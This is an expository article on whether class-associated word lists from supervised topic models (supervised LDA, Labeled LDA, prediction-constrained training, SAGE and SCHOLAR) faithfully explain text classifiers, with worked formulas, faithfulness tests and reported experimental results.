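# Topic models tied to class labels as global explanations of text classifiers

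## Text classifiers, topics and global explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Its makers usually train it on texts that people have already labelled, rather than writing the rules by hand. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. For each new text, the classifier computes a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one.

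The simplest classifiers use a bag of words, which records how often each word appears in a text but ignores word order. If such a classifier adds up one weight per word, the weights show which words push a text towards which class. Many newer classifiers build on a large neural network such as BERT, a language model that converts a passage into a long list of numbers. These classifiers are often more accurate, but nobody can read their millions of weights this way.

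One proposed remedy is to train the classifier together with a topic model, a statistical model that finds recurring themes in a collection of texts and represents each theme by its words. The combined system produces a ranked list of words for each class, called a class word list. Researchers who build these systems offer the lists as a global explanation, an account of how the classifier behaves over all inputs. Whether the lists provide such an account depends on how the system produces them and what checks, if any, researchers have done.

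### What a class word list is for

In *Classification Aware Neural Topic Model for COVID-19 Disinformation Categorisation*, Song, Petrak and colleagues (2020) built a classifier for fact-checkers that sorts false claims about the pandemic into ten categories, including conspiracies, virus transmission and medical advice. They wanted journalists to understand why a claim was put in its category, so the system's explanations include a word list for each category, which they called a "class-associated topic". A journalist who reads the list for "conspiracies" can at least consider whether the words are typical of conspiracy theories or an accident of the training data.

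Courts and their critics may also want to know what drives a classifier that reads legal cases, since a model trained on old judgments can reproduce the biases in them. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, studied such a classifier on 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with ten articles of the Convention as its classes. If names of nationalities ranked high in the word list for one article, an auditor would know where to start investigating. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues more generally that explanations can expose errors, failure modes and bias, and help people decide how far to rely on a model's output.

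A word list for each class is also short. Ten lists of ten words fit on a page, whereas explanations of 11,000 individual judgments do not. This brevity is useful only if the lists describe the classifier, which is in doubt because of where the words come from.

### Topics and latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* gives the standard definition of a topic as a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary. Every word has some probability under every topic, and most of these probabilities are close to zero. In Blei's example of a genetics topic, "gene" has a probability of 0.04, "dna" 0.02 and "genetic" 0.01. People usually look only at the ten or so most probable words and take them as the topic's meaning.

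Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced, is the basic model of this family. It rests on an imaginary account of how documents arise. The topics exist beforehand, and each document then comes about in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions at random: 60 per cent genetics and 40 per cent data analysis, for instance. (The Dirichlet distribution, which supplies these random proportions, gives the model its name.)
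2. For each word position in the document, draw a topic according to those proportions.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution over the vocabulary.

Nobody supposes that people write this way. The account is useful because it yields a probability for every possible document. If θₖ is the proportion of topic k in a document and βₖ(w) the probability of word w under that topic, then the chance that any given position holds w is

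p(w) = the sum over all topics k of θₖ × βₖ(w).

With the proportions above, and a data-analysis topic in which "gene" practically never occurs, the chance of "gene" at each position is 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.024. To fit the model, an algorithm works backwards from the actual documents, searching for the topics and proportions that would make them probable. Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. One of the most frequent topics had the top words "human", "genome", "dna", "genetic" and "genes", and another had "computer", "models", "information" and "data".

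The algorithm was given no subject headings. It found these groupings because words on the same theme tend to appear in the same documents, and it ignored word order. LDA therefore describes a collection of texts without involving a classifier. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues write that they "make no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions over sets of words. Later researchers who offer topics as explanations of a classifier are claiming much more.

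### The variational autoencoder

Researchers cannot fit LDA exactly, because that would require summing over every possible assignment of topics to words, so they use approximations. Srivastava and Sutton (2017) explain in *Autoencoding Variational Inference For Topic Models* that, with older approximations, even a small change to the model's assumptions can require a new fitting algorithm to be derived. Attaching a classifier to a topic model is one such change.

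The variational autoencoder removes most of this labour. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) presented it as a general method, not one specifically for text. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, trained together. The encoder is a neural network that takes in a document x and produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of a modest number of latent values. The program then draws the latent values z at random around those means by computing z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is random noise. The decoder takes z and produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary. In a topic model, the latent values serve as topic proportions, and the decoder can be as simple as a table with one row of word weights per topic. A topic is usually shown as the ten highest-weighted words in its row.

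Training adjusts both parts so as to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x), p(z) ).

The first term measures reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given the latent values, assigns high probability to the words in the document. For a bag of words, it is the sum of each word's count multiplied by the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives that word. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z | x), the distribution of latent values that the encoder produces for this document, departs from p(z), a reference distribution chosen in advance. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving every document its own idiosyncratic code. However, Srivastava and Sutton describe runs in which the penalty dominated early in training and all the topics came out identical. They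 fixed this by changing the training settings.

Once the method worked for LDA, Srivastava and Sutton could alter the model by changing one line of code. Their variant, ProdLDA, does not require each topic to be a probability distribution. The word weights can take any value, and the model combines the topics before converting the result to probabilities. Neural topic models often do the same, so it is safer to think of a topic as a weighting of the vocabulary learned from which words occur together. ProdLDA's topics scored higher than LDA's on topic coherence, an automatic measure of how often a topic's top words occur together in texts. Coherence is a fair test of whether the words form a theme, but it involves no classifier, so a high score is not evidence that the theme is related to a prediction.

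Neither term of the training objective contains a class label. The reconstruction term sums over every occurrence of every word, so the decoder's weights depend on word counts in the collection. A word may therefore matter a great deal for reconstructing a document but not at all for classifying it. Designers who want a word list for each class must bring in the classes some other way, and the systems differ mainly in how they do this.

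### Local and global, self-explaining and post-hoc

Most research on explaining classifiers concerns single predictions. A local explanation shows why one input received its label, for example by highlighting five words in a review. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 papers from the main conferences, of which 46 offer local explanations and four offer global ones. As Danilevsky and colleagues point out, part of this imbalance comes from the survey's focus, because they looked for work that justifies predictions and left out work on a model's general behaviour.

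*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "global" to mean that a person can understand "the whole logic of a model", a standard that no list of ten words could meet. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, give a definition that a short list could meet to a measurable degree. For an input x and a small set K of features, the local relevance of K is the probability that the classifier f gives x the same label as a random input z that agrees with x on every feature in K. The global relevance of K is the average of that probability over random inputs x. In their example of a loan classifier, income alone may determine the decision for one applicant and still have low global relevance, because for other applicants the decision depends on income and debt together.

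Koriche and Bounia assume that features vary independently of one another, and under that assumption a feature with no effect on the label adds nothing to the score. But in real texts, words such as "vaccine" and "dose" tend to occur together, so a word that has no effect on the classifier's output can look informative because it co-occurs with words that do. Topic models rely on this same co-occurrence to form topics.

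Post-hoc methods explain a trained classifier without changing it. The best-known are LIME and SHAP, which score each word in a text by its contribution to one prediction. A self-explaining model instead produces its explanation along with its prediction. Danilevsky and colleagues add the condition that this explanation must use information the model produces while making the prediction. A decision tree meets the condition because it makes its prediction by following the same branches that a person reads. Song and colleagues describe their own classifier as self-explaining and its class word lists as a global explanation. It is less clear that a topic model joined to a classifier meets the condition, because the words are in the decoder, and a classifier that works from the latent values does not need the decoder to predict a label.

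### Plausibility, faithfulness and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction. Neither guarantees the other. In their example, a judge consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and takes its explanation as the program's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case, since it gives the judge unfounded confidence.

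Class word lists are especially prone to this danger. A list for "vaccines" that begins with "vaccine", "trial" and "dose" will look right, because anyone could have written it without seeing the classifier. People are less likely to check a list that looks plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that the "inherent interpretability" of models designed to be interpretable has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc method.

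Jacovi and Goldberg would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task, than label it faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. Measuring the degree of faithfulness seems right for word lists too.

Fidelity is a narrower notion. It applies to a surrogate, a simple, readable model trained to copy a classifier's predictions. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, measure it as the agreement between the two:

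fidelity = (inputs to which surrogate and classifier give the same label) / (all inputs tested).

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still give a wrong account of the classifier. Suppose that "dull" and "boring" always occur together in a set of reviews, and that the classifier's output depends only on "boring". A surrogate with a single rule about "dull" would agree with the classifier on every review. Danilevsky and colleagues raise the more general worry that a surrogate and the original model may reach their predictions by completely different mechanisms. A bare class word list makes no predictions, so it has no fidelity until someone adds a rule for using it, such as choosing the class whose listed words occur most often in the text.

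### Removing the words

The most direct check on an explanation that names words is to take them out and see what happens. This is the word-removal test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, gave the test its usual form. Let x be the text, e the words that the explanation names, and m the probability that the classifier gives to the label it originally predicted. Then

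comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without e)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(e).

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the words named by the explanation are removed, and it should be large for a faithful explanation. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability drops to 0.35 without the named words and to 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10, which are both good results. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the classifier became more confident after the named words were removed.

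Many methods give every word a score but set no cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the measures over deletions of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. They ran the same procedure with random scores for comparison. On film reviews, LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking. Ranking words by attention, the weights with which a neural network combines the parts of its input, gave a lower comprehensiveness than LIME, 0.129. Yet the attention ranking was more plausible, in that it agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence.

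DeYoung and colleagues wrote these formulas for explanations of single texts. The formulas also apply to a class word list if e stands for the listed words that occur in a text and the experimenter averages over many texts predicted to belong to the class. Removing a list of common words deletes more of each text than removing a list of rare ones, so the control should remove the same number of random words.

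The test itself has weaknesses. Deleting words produces a text unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output may shift for that reason alone. If two words each suffice for the prediction, deleting either one changes nothing, although both matter; Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this type assume that each part of the input contributes independently. A good score is also evidence only of faithfulness. El Kacemi and colleagues retrained their legal classifier with a penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes. Demographic disparity in its predictions did not fall and its accuracy stayed level, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations worsened in all five training runs. They conclude that an auditor has to measure fairness directly and cannot infer it from the quality of explanations. A word list may help an auditor decide where to look for bias, but it cannot show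 that a classifier is unbiased.

### Predicting the classifier

Another check starts from what an explanation is supposed to do for the person who reads it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer foresee the model's output on related inputs. They applied the principle to the explanations that large language models give of their own answers. An observer, in their case another language model, is given a question, the first model's answer and a second question that differs from the first in at most two details. It predicts the first model's answer to the second question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

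normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 per cent. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. They also found that 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

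The idea is easy to apply to class word lists. Researchers can show people some texts, with and without the list, and ask which label the classifier will give. They must ask for the classifier's label, not the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an invented system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the silly-looking explanations, even though none of the highlights would show how the system made its predictions.

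The choice of texts matters just as much. If the classifier is accurate and the texts are ordinary, a list of words typical of each class would help people guess the label even if the classifier did not use those words. Pairs of texts that differ by a word or two are a much harder test. If removing "dose" does not change the prediction, a reader who trusted a list with "dose" at the top will wrongly guess that it does.

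### Three questions for every list

Both kinds of test rely on the same distinction. A word is frequent in a class if many texts of that class contain it, whereas it causes the class to be predicted if adding or removing it changes the classifier's output. Many words meet both conditions, which is why lists of frequent words are often mistaken for explanations. Three questions about the system that produced a list can help determine whether it records frequency or causal effect.

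1. Are the listed words on the path from text to prediction? The answer is a matter of design, and a diagram of the model usually settles it. If one could delete the component that holds the word weights and the trained classifier would still give the same labels, the words are off the path.
2. Does the list rank words by frequency or by influence? This depends on what the training procedure fitted the weights to: the counts of words in the texts, or the classifier's response to them.
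3. Did anyone test the list, by changing the texts or by asking people to predict the classifier? A high coherence score does not count as a test in this sense, and neither does a reader's remark that the words look sensible.

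## Supervised LDA and Labeled LDA

LDA does not use labels, so researchers who want to classify texts with it often fit topics to the words first, then train an ordinary classifier on each document's topic proportions. The classifier learns a weight for each topic, and the top words of the topics with the largest weights can serve as a word list for the class.

Nothing in the first stage of this two-stage baseline steers the topics towards the classes, so the topics may be of little use for predicting them. Blei and McAuliffe (2007), in *Supervised topic models*, give the example of film reviews. Topics that separate "excellent" from "terrible" would help to predict a rating, but LDA may well group the reviews by genre if that is the dominant pattern in the words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Text Classification and Summarization via A Class-Specified Topic Model*, show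 the problem on posts from 20 internet newsgroups. They fitted 71 topics and computed each topic's average share of each newsgroup. A topic headed by "team", "game" and "hockey" belonged almost entirely to the hockey group. Another, headed by "one", "would" and "people", was spread across all the groups, as were several more. Such topics give a classifier little help in telling the newsgroups apart.

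### Supervised LDA

Blei and McAuliffe proposed to fit the topics and the regression together. Their model, supervised LDA, adds a step to LDA's imaginary account of how documents arise. Once the document has its words, the model draws a response y, such as a star rating, from a normal distribution:

y ~ N( η₁z̄₁ + η₂z̄₂ + … + η_K z̄_K , σ² ).

Here z̄ₖ is the share of the document's words that came from topic k, ηₖ is the coefficient for that topic, and σ² is the variance the topics don't explain. Suppose a praise topic has a coefficient of 2, a complaint topic −3 and a plot topic 0. A review with half its words from the praise topic, a tenth from the complaint topic and the rest from the plot topic has a predicted response of 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.7. If another tenth of the words came from the complaint topic instead of the plot topic, the prediction would be 0.4. When the response is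 one of two classes, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the same weighted sum s into a probability.

The formula uses z̄, the share of the document's actual words assigned to each topic, rather than θ, the underlying proportions from which the model draws those assignments. If it used θ and there were enough topics, some topics could account only for the ratings and others only for the words. The topics that accounted only for the ratings would have no meaningful words to list. Using z̄ ensures that any topic that affects the rating also accounts for some of the text.

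The fitting algorithm alternates between dividing each word occurrence among the topics and re-estimating the topics and coefficients from the result. In LDA, the division depends on how probable the word is under each topic and how prominent the topic is in the document. Supervised LDA adds a term that favours divisions which bring the predicted rating closer to the true one. If "dull" occurs mostly in bad reviews, the algorithm therefore tends to assign its occurrences to topics with low coefficients. As in LDA, a word's probability under a topic is proportional to the number of its occurrences assigned to that topic, so the ratings affect a word's rank within a topic only through these assignments.

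In 2007 Blei and McAuliffe tested the model on 5,006 newspaper film reviews with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They measured predictive R², the fraction of the variation in ratings that the predictions capture on reviews held out from training. Supervised LDA reached 0.500 and clearly outperformed the two-stage baseline. The lasso, a regression directly on word frequencies that sets most of its weights to zero, reached 0.457. *MedLDA* (2009), which introduced a variant of supervised LDA trained with a criterion from support vector machines, reports 0.458 for another regression on word frequencies, also below supervised LDA. The lead over regression on words nearly disappeared in a longer version of Blei and McAuliffe's paper, also called *Supervised Topic Models* (2010), which cut the vocabulary to 2,180 words by dropping very common and very rare ones. Supervised LDA then reached 0.432, against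 0.426 for regression on words. Supervised LDA kept a larger lead on amendments to bills in the US Senate, where the response was an estimate of each amendment's political leaning. It reached 0.27 against 0.15 for one Congress and 0.23 against 0.16 for the next.

The topics look reasonable, at least at the extremes. In the 2010 model of the film reviews, "powerful" and "complex" are in a topic with a large positive coefficient, and "waste" and "unbearable" are in one with a large negative coefficient. The 2007 model has ten topics, with coefficients on a scale from −30 to 20. One of its lists is "least, problem, unfortunately, supposed, worse, flat, dull". But another is "one, from, there, which, who, much, what", which seems to reveal little about what makes a film good or bad. Neither paper tested the lists by removing words from reviews or by asking people to predict the model's ratings.

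### One topic for each label

In supervised LDA, topics have no names, and several may relate to the same class. *Labeled LDA* (Ramage, Hall and colleagues, 2009) gives every label exactly one topic, so the topic's top words are the word list for that class. The researchers wanted to know which words on a web page belonged with which of the tags that users of the bookmarking site del.icio.us had given it. For example, a page on English prose may carry the tags "grammar", "style" and "books".

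Labeled LDA restricts LDA so that each document may use only the topics of its own labels. Every word on a page tagged "grammar" and "style" must come from one of those two topics. The fitting algorithm goes through the words repeatedly and randomly reassigns each one to one of its page's topics. The probability of choosing "grammar" is proportional to the word's current probability under the grammar topic, multiplied by the number of other words on the page assigned to "grammar", with small constants added to keep probabilities above zero. A word that appears on many grammar pages, whatever their other tags, gradually collects in the grammar topic.

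The restriction is useful only when documents have several labels. If each has one, every word must go to that label's topic, so fitting the model amounts to counting words. Ramage and colleagues note that the model then gives documents the same probabilities as naive Bayes, an old and simple classifier that relies on word frequencies in each class. So for a classifier that assigns one class per text, Labeled LDA lists the most common words of each class, apart from any filtered out beforehand. Word frequency still affects the lists when pages have several labels. The list for "books" includes "book", "library" and "review", but also "posted" and "copyright", which probably come from the standard text around the edges of web pages.

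Ramage and colleagues had three people compare passages chosen by Labeled LDA with passages chosen by a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time. For each of 149 pairs of a page and one of its tags, each system selected the 15-word passage that best matched the tag. Labeled LDA scored a passage by the probability that the tag's topic had generated its words. The SVM was trained separately for each tag and applied to each passage as if it were a whole document. For the tag "grammar" on the prose guide, Labeled LDA's passage included the phrase "the rules of usage", while the SVM's passage recommended the book to students. The judges did not know which system had chosen which passage, and could prefer either or neither. They preferred Labeled LDA's passage for 72 pairs and the SVM's for 21, and found no clear winner for the other 56. All three judges rated 51 of the pairs,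 and they unanimously preferred Labeled LDA's passage for 24 of these and the SVM's for two.

This is good evidence that the topics contain words people associate with the tags. However, it only supports the topics' plausibility, because the judges rated how well a passage suited a tag, and nobody checked whether the model would still have predicted the tag with the passage removed. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the SVM, which was trained on whole pages averaging 781 words but had to score 15-word fragments.

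As a classifier, Labeled LDA had mixed results in 2009. The researchers used F1, a score that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found. On del.icio.us pages, Labeled LDA scored 52.1 per cent against the SVM's 39.3 when every decision counted equally, but only 39.9 against 39.0 when every label counted equally. The researchers also tested eight sets of pages from the Yahoo directory, where most pages had only one label. The SVM scored higher on all eight when every decision counted equally, and Labeled LDA scored higher on five when every label counted equally.

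### Why the words are on the path

To predict a new document's rating, supervised LDA runs ordinary LDA inference on the words, leaving out the unknown rating. It divides each word among the topics according to the table of word probabilities, averages these divisions to get the topic shares, and multiplies the shares by the coefficients. Labeled LDA cannot restrict a new document to the topics of its labels, because the labels are unknown. Ramage and colleagues therefore let the document use every topic and assigned the labels whose topics had a large enough share.

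Supervised LDA and Labeled LDA both make predictions using the same table that supplies their word lists. They need the table to compute a text's topic shares, and they need those shares to predict a label, so the listed words are part of how the model makes its prediction. Neural topic models generally lose this connection because they compute the topic values with a separate encoder.

Being on the path does not make a word influential. Its influence depends on how it divides among the topics, whereas the usual list ranks words by their probability under a single topic. Take a review that draws equally on a praise topic and a complaint topic, and suppose that "movie" has a probability of 0.02 under both. It would stand near the top of both lists, yet each occurrence would divide evenly and favour neither. Now suppose that "dull" has a probability of 0.001 under the complaint topic and 0.00001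 under the praise topic. It might not make the top ten of either, but 99 per cent of each occurrence would go to the complaint topic and pull the predicted rating down. More exactly, if the other words' divisions stay fixed, adding a word to a document of N words changes the predicted rating by

(average coefficient of the topics the word goes to − current prediction) / (N + 1).

This expression does not include the word's overall frequency. Ranking words by probability can therefore be a poor guide to their influence, even when the model makes every prediction through the table.

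### One label against hundreds of words

There is a further doubt about whether the topics in supervised LDA have much to do with the labels at all. The model's training makes the words and the label jointly as probable as possible, and for each document

log p(words, label) = log p(words) + log p(label | words).

The film reviews in the 2007 experiment averaged about 320 words, with a log probability of roughly −6.4 per word, so the first term was around −2,000. If the label were either "good" or "bad", a coin toss would give a second term of −0.69 and a perfect prediction would give zero. Going from a coin toss to perfect prediction would improve the total about as much as raising the average log probability per word by 0.002. A set of topics that describes genres slightly better can therefore score higher than one that separates good reviews from bad.

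Hughes, Hope and colleagues (2018) argue in *Semi-Supervised Prediction-Constrained Topic Models* that supervised LDA will learn topics indistinguishable from those of plain LDA when documents are much longer than their labels, as they are in most applications. They cite a 2012 survey of clinical texts in which supervised topic models predicted little or no better than the two-stage baseline, particularly with more than about ten topics. The clear gain on film ratings in 2007 suggests that their argument is too strong as a general rule. Still, Blei and McAuliffe themselves warned in 2010 that, when only some documents in a collection have labels, care is needed to ensure that the labels "exert sufficient influence on the fit".

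Power-sLDA addresses this problem by counting each label many times, but that worsens a mismatch between training and prediction. During training, the algorithm infers a document's topic shares from its words and label together, while at prediction it has only the words. A repeated label can determine the topic shares almost by itself, so the model may learn topics that would not be inferred from the words alone.

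Hughes and colleagues demonstrated both problems on artificial data. They generated 500 documents from a vocabulary of nine words, with four groups of words that tended to occur together. They labelled a fifth of the documents positive at random, then put a particular signal word once into every positive document and removed it from all the others. The signal word therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the four groups were irrelevant. Given four topics, LDA, supervised LDA and MedLDA all recovered the four groups, and none had a topic in which the signal word was prominent. Power-sLDA predicted the labels well when it could use them to infer the topic shares, but very badly when it had only the words. A reader of supervised LDA's class word lists would have seen coherent themes but little sign of the word that predicted the label.

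### Reading a coefficient

The coefficients that connect topics to classes are also easy to misread because a document's topic shares sum to one, so one topic's share can grow only if others shrink. Moving a tenth of a document's words from topic j to topic k changes the weighted sum by 0.1 × (ηₖ − ηⱼ). A topic with a coefficient of 2 therefore raises the prediction if it replaces a topic with a coefficient of −3, but lowers it if it replaces one with a coefficient of 5.

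For the same reason, supervised LDA needs no separate constant term. Adding 1 to every coefficient adds 1 to every prediction, so the coefficients also set the general level of the predictions. In the artificial data, the four topics of plain LDA had coefficients of −2.0, −1.6, −1.2 and −0.8 for the positive label. All are negative because only a fifth of the documents were positive, which corresponds to a weighted sum of about −1.4. The topic with −0.8 made the positive label more likely than average, but a class word list assembled from topics with positive coefficients would have been empty.

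### Prediction-constrained training

Several methods try to give the label more weight, and *Prediction Focused Topic Models for Electronic Health Records* (2019) lists power-sLDA, MedLDA and BP-sLDA among them. BP-sLDA drops the term for the words and trains the topics only to predict the label. Hughes and colleagues look for a compromise. They ask for the topics that best account for the words, on condition that the error in predicting labels from words stays below a chosen limit. This is equivalent to maximising, over all documents, the sum of

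log p(words) + λ × log p(label | words),

where a stricter limit corresponds to a larger λ. With λ = 1 this is the ordinary joint objective. A larger λ corrects the imbalance, and the researchers suggest starting from about the number of words in an average document. The difference from power-sLDA is in what λ multiplies. Power-sLDA strengthens the link between the label and topic shares that the label has helped to choose. Prediction-constrained training strengthens the probability of the label given the words alone, which is what the model has to compute in use. In practice the algorithm finds the best topic shares for a document's words in about 100 small steps, predicts the label from them, and then traces the error back through all those steps to adjust the topics.

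On the artificial data, with λ at 10 or more, only this method produced topics that gave the signal word a high probability. In 2018 it matched logistic regression, a standard classifier with one weight per word, on film reviews. With 100 topics, it did better than logistic regression when only 5 or 10 per cent of the training reviews had labels, since it could also learn from the unlabelled reviews. The gains on real data were otherwise modest. In *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) predicted seven attributes of restaurants, such as whether they deliver, from their Yelp reviews. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

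| Method (50 topics, except logistic regression) | What training maximises | Average AUC, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage baseline | log p(words), then a classifier | 0.867 |
| Prediction-constrained, λ = 10 | log p(words) + 10 × log p(label given words) | 0.871 |
| Prediction-constrained, λ = 1,000 | log p(words) + 1,000 × log p(label given words) | 0.879 |
| BP-sLDA | log p(label given words) | 0.885 |
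| Logistic regression | log p(label given words), without topics | 0.896 |

The more the training concentrated on the label, the better the predictions and the less readable the topics. The classifier without topics predicted best. In the same paper, Hughes and colleagues predicted which antidepressants would help a patient, treating the diagnoses, procedures and medicines in the patient's record as words. For the drug bupropion, the prediction-constrained topic that counted most towards predicted success was about migraine. The corresponding BP-sLDA topic was a jumble of unrelated codes, and a clinician confirmed that BP-sLDA's topics made little medical sense. This is a reason to prefer the prediction-constrained topics when looking for medical hypotheses, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful. BP-sLDA's predictions depend just as directly on its topics, so an accurate account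 of that model would have to be just as hard to read.

In the 2018 paper, Hughes and colleagues follow one topic through training on a similar task and show how much the usual list of most probable codes can hide. The topic's coefficient for success with the drug citalopram was −1.6 in plain LDA and +0.3 after prediction-constrained training, but five of its seven most probable codes stayed the same, and a 15-minute office visit headed both lists. The change was visible only when they ranked codes by the probability of the topic given the code. Vaccines for meningitis and polio then ranked highest in the original topic, and a test for strep throat and a skin condition ranked highest in the new one. This ranking is closer to influence because it reflects how each code's occurrences are divided among topics, but it can favor rare codes too much, putting one that appears in only a handful of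 records first.

The method also needs many restarts, and Hughes and colleagues found that a small change in λ could lead to very different topics. The word list for a class may therefore depend a good deal on a setting that readers never see.

*Discriminative Topic Modeling with Logistic LDA* (Korshunova, Fedoryszak et al., 2019) models the probability of a topic given a word directly. In LDA's table, the probabilities of all words under one topic sum to one, whereas in logistic LDA the probabilities of all topics for one word sum to one. Logistic LDA does not model how words are generated. When it has one topic per class and is trained only on labels, a word does not get a higher weight merely because it is common. A neural network can replace the table so that the model can handle collections of tweets or images, but when each item is a whole tweet or image, there are no word weights to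 list.

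## SCHOLAR: a neural topic model with labels

Supervised LDA and Labeled LDA each needed its own fitting algorithm. A variational autoencoder makes that unnecessary. *Neural Models for Documents with Metadata* (Card, Tan and Smith, 2018) introduced SCHOLAR, a topic model built with one that can also use a document's date, newspaper or class. *A Neural Framework for Generalized Topic Models* (2017), by the same authors, described an earlier version.

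SCHOLAR can treat a class label in two ways. As a covariate, the label influences the words, so the model gives "dull" a higher probability in a negative review. When the label is an outcome, the model predicts it from the document's topics, as in supervised LDA. Film reviews marked positive or negative suit either treatment, and the user chooses one. Both yield words for each class, but the first gives words that the label makes more likely, while the second gives words from topics that predict the label.

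### Words as deviations from a background

The covariate treatment follows SAGE, the sparse additive generative model that Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011) introduced in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*. LDA has to learn afresh for every topic that "the" and "of" are common. SAGE records the overall frequency of each word once, as a background, and then stores only how each class departs from it:

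p(w | class y) ∝ exp( m(w) + η_y(w) ).

Here m(w) is the logarithm of the word's frequency in the whole collection, and η_y(w) is the deviation for class y. The sign ∝ means the model divides each result by the total of all results, so the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that "film" makes up 20 of every 1,000 words both in all reviews and in the negative ones, while "dull" makes up 0.2 overall and 0.8 in the negative ones. Ignoring the division, "film" has a deviation of zero for the negative class and "dull" has a deviation of log 4, about 1.4. Ranking by probability puts "film" above "dull", but ranking by deviation puts "dull" above "film", because deviation from the background measures how distinctive a word is of the class rather than how common it is there.

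SAGE uses a prior that pulls every deviation towards zero. Without it, a word that occurs only twice, both times in negative reviews, could top the list. A deviation can grow only if the word's count in the class differs enough from the expected count to overcome the pull, which rarely happens with two occurrences. Eisenstein and colleagues fitted 50 topics to papers from a machine-learning conference and found that SAGE's topics hardly differed in their use of the rarest words, whereas LDA's differed most on those words. They suspect that this makes LDA's topics harder to interpret, because rare words that never appear among a topic's top words may determine which documents the model assigns to it.

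Without any topics, SAGE is a classifier in the style of naive Bayes, which chooses the class that makes the text's words most probable. When it compares classes A and B, the background cancels out, and each occurrence of a word w changes the log odds in favour of A by

η_A(w) − η_B(w) − (log Z_A − log Z_B),

where Z is the total by which the model divides for each class. The part with Z is the same for every word, so the difference between the two deviations ranks words by their influence on the choice. The deviations are therefore on the path from text to prediction, and they come much closer to measuring influence than the word probabilities in supervised LDA do. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the classifier on posts from 20 newsgroups with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It beat ordinary naive Bayes at every size of training set, by more than ten percentage points when there were few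 training texts.

### How SCHOLAR works

SCHOLAR's decoder adds topics to this scheme. For a document of class c with topic proportions θ, it computes

p(w) ∝ exp( d(w) + sum over k of θₖBₖ(w) + C_c(w) + sum over k of θₖI_{k,c}(w) ).

- d(w) is the background log-frequency of the word.
- Bₖ(w) is its weight in topic k.
- C_c(w) is the deviation for class c, whatever the topic.
- I_{k,c}(w) is an optional interaction, a further deviation that applies when a document of class c is about topic k.

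In an invented example, an article favours immigration and is half about border patrols. If "desert" has a weight of 4 in the border topic, a class deviation of 0.2 and an interaction of 1, the terms added to the background sum to 2 + 0.2 + 0.5, or 2.7. Before the division, this multiplies the background frequency of "desert" by about 15. If the label is an outcome instead of a covariate, the decoder has no C or I terms for it, so the label affects the word weights only through the topics.

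SCHOLAR trains like other variational autoencoders, except that the encoder takes in the label and any covariates along with the word counts. In the 2018 experiments, the encoder used a table of 300 numbers per word, a simple nonlinear function, and a final layer that gave a mean and a spread for each topic. The program draws a value for each topic and converts these values into proportions θ that sum to one. If the label is an outcome, a small network with one hidden layer computes the probability of each class from θ, and the training objective adds a term for the log probability of the correct label. This term gets no extra weight, so one label is still weighed against all the words in a document, as in supervised LDA.

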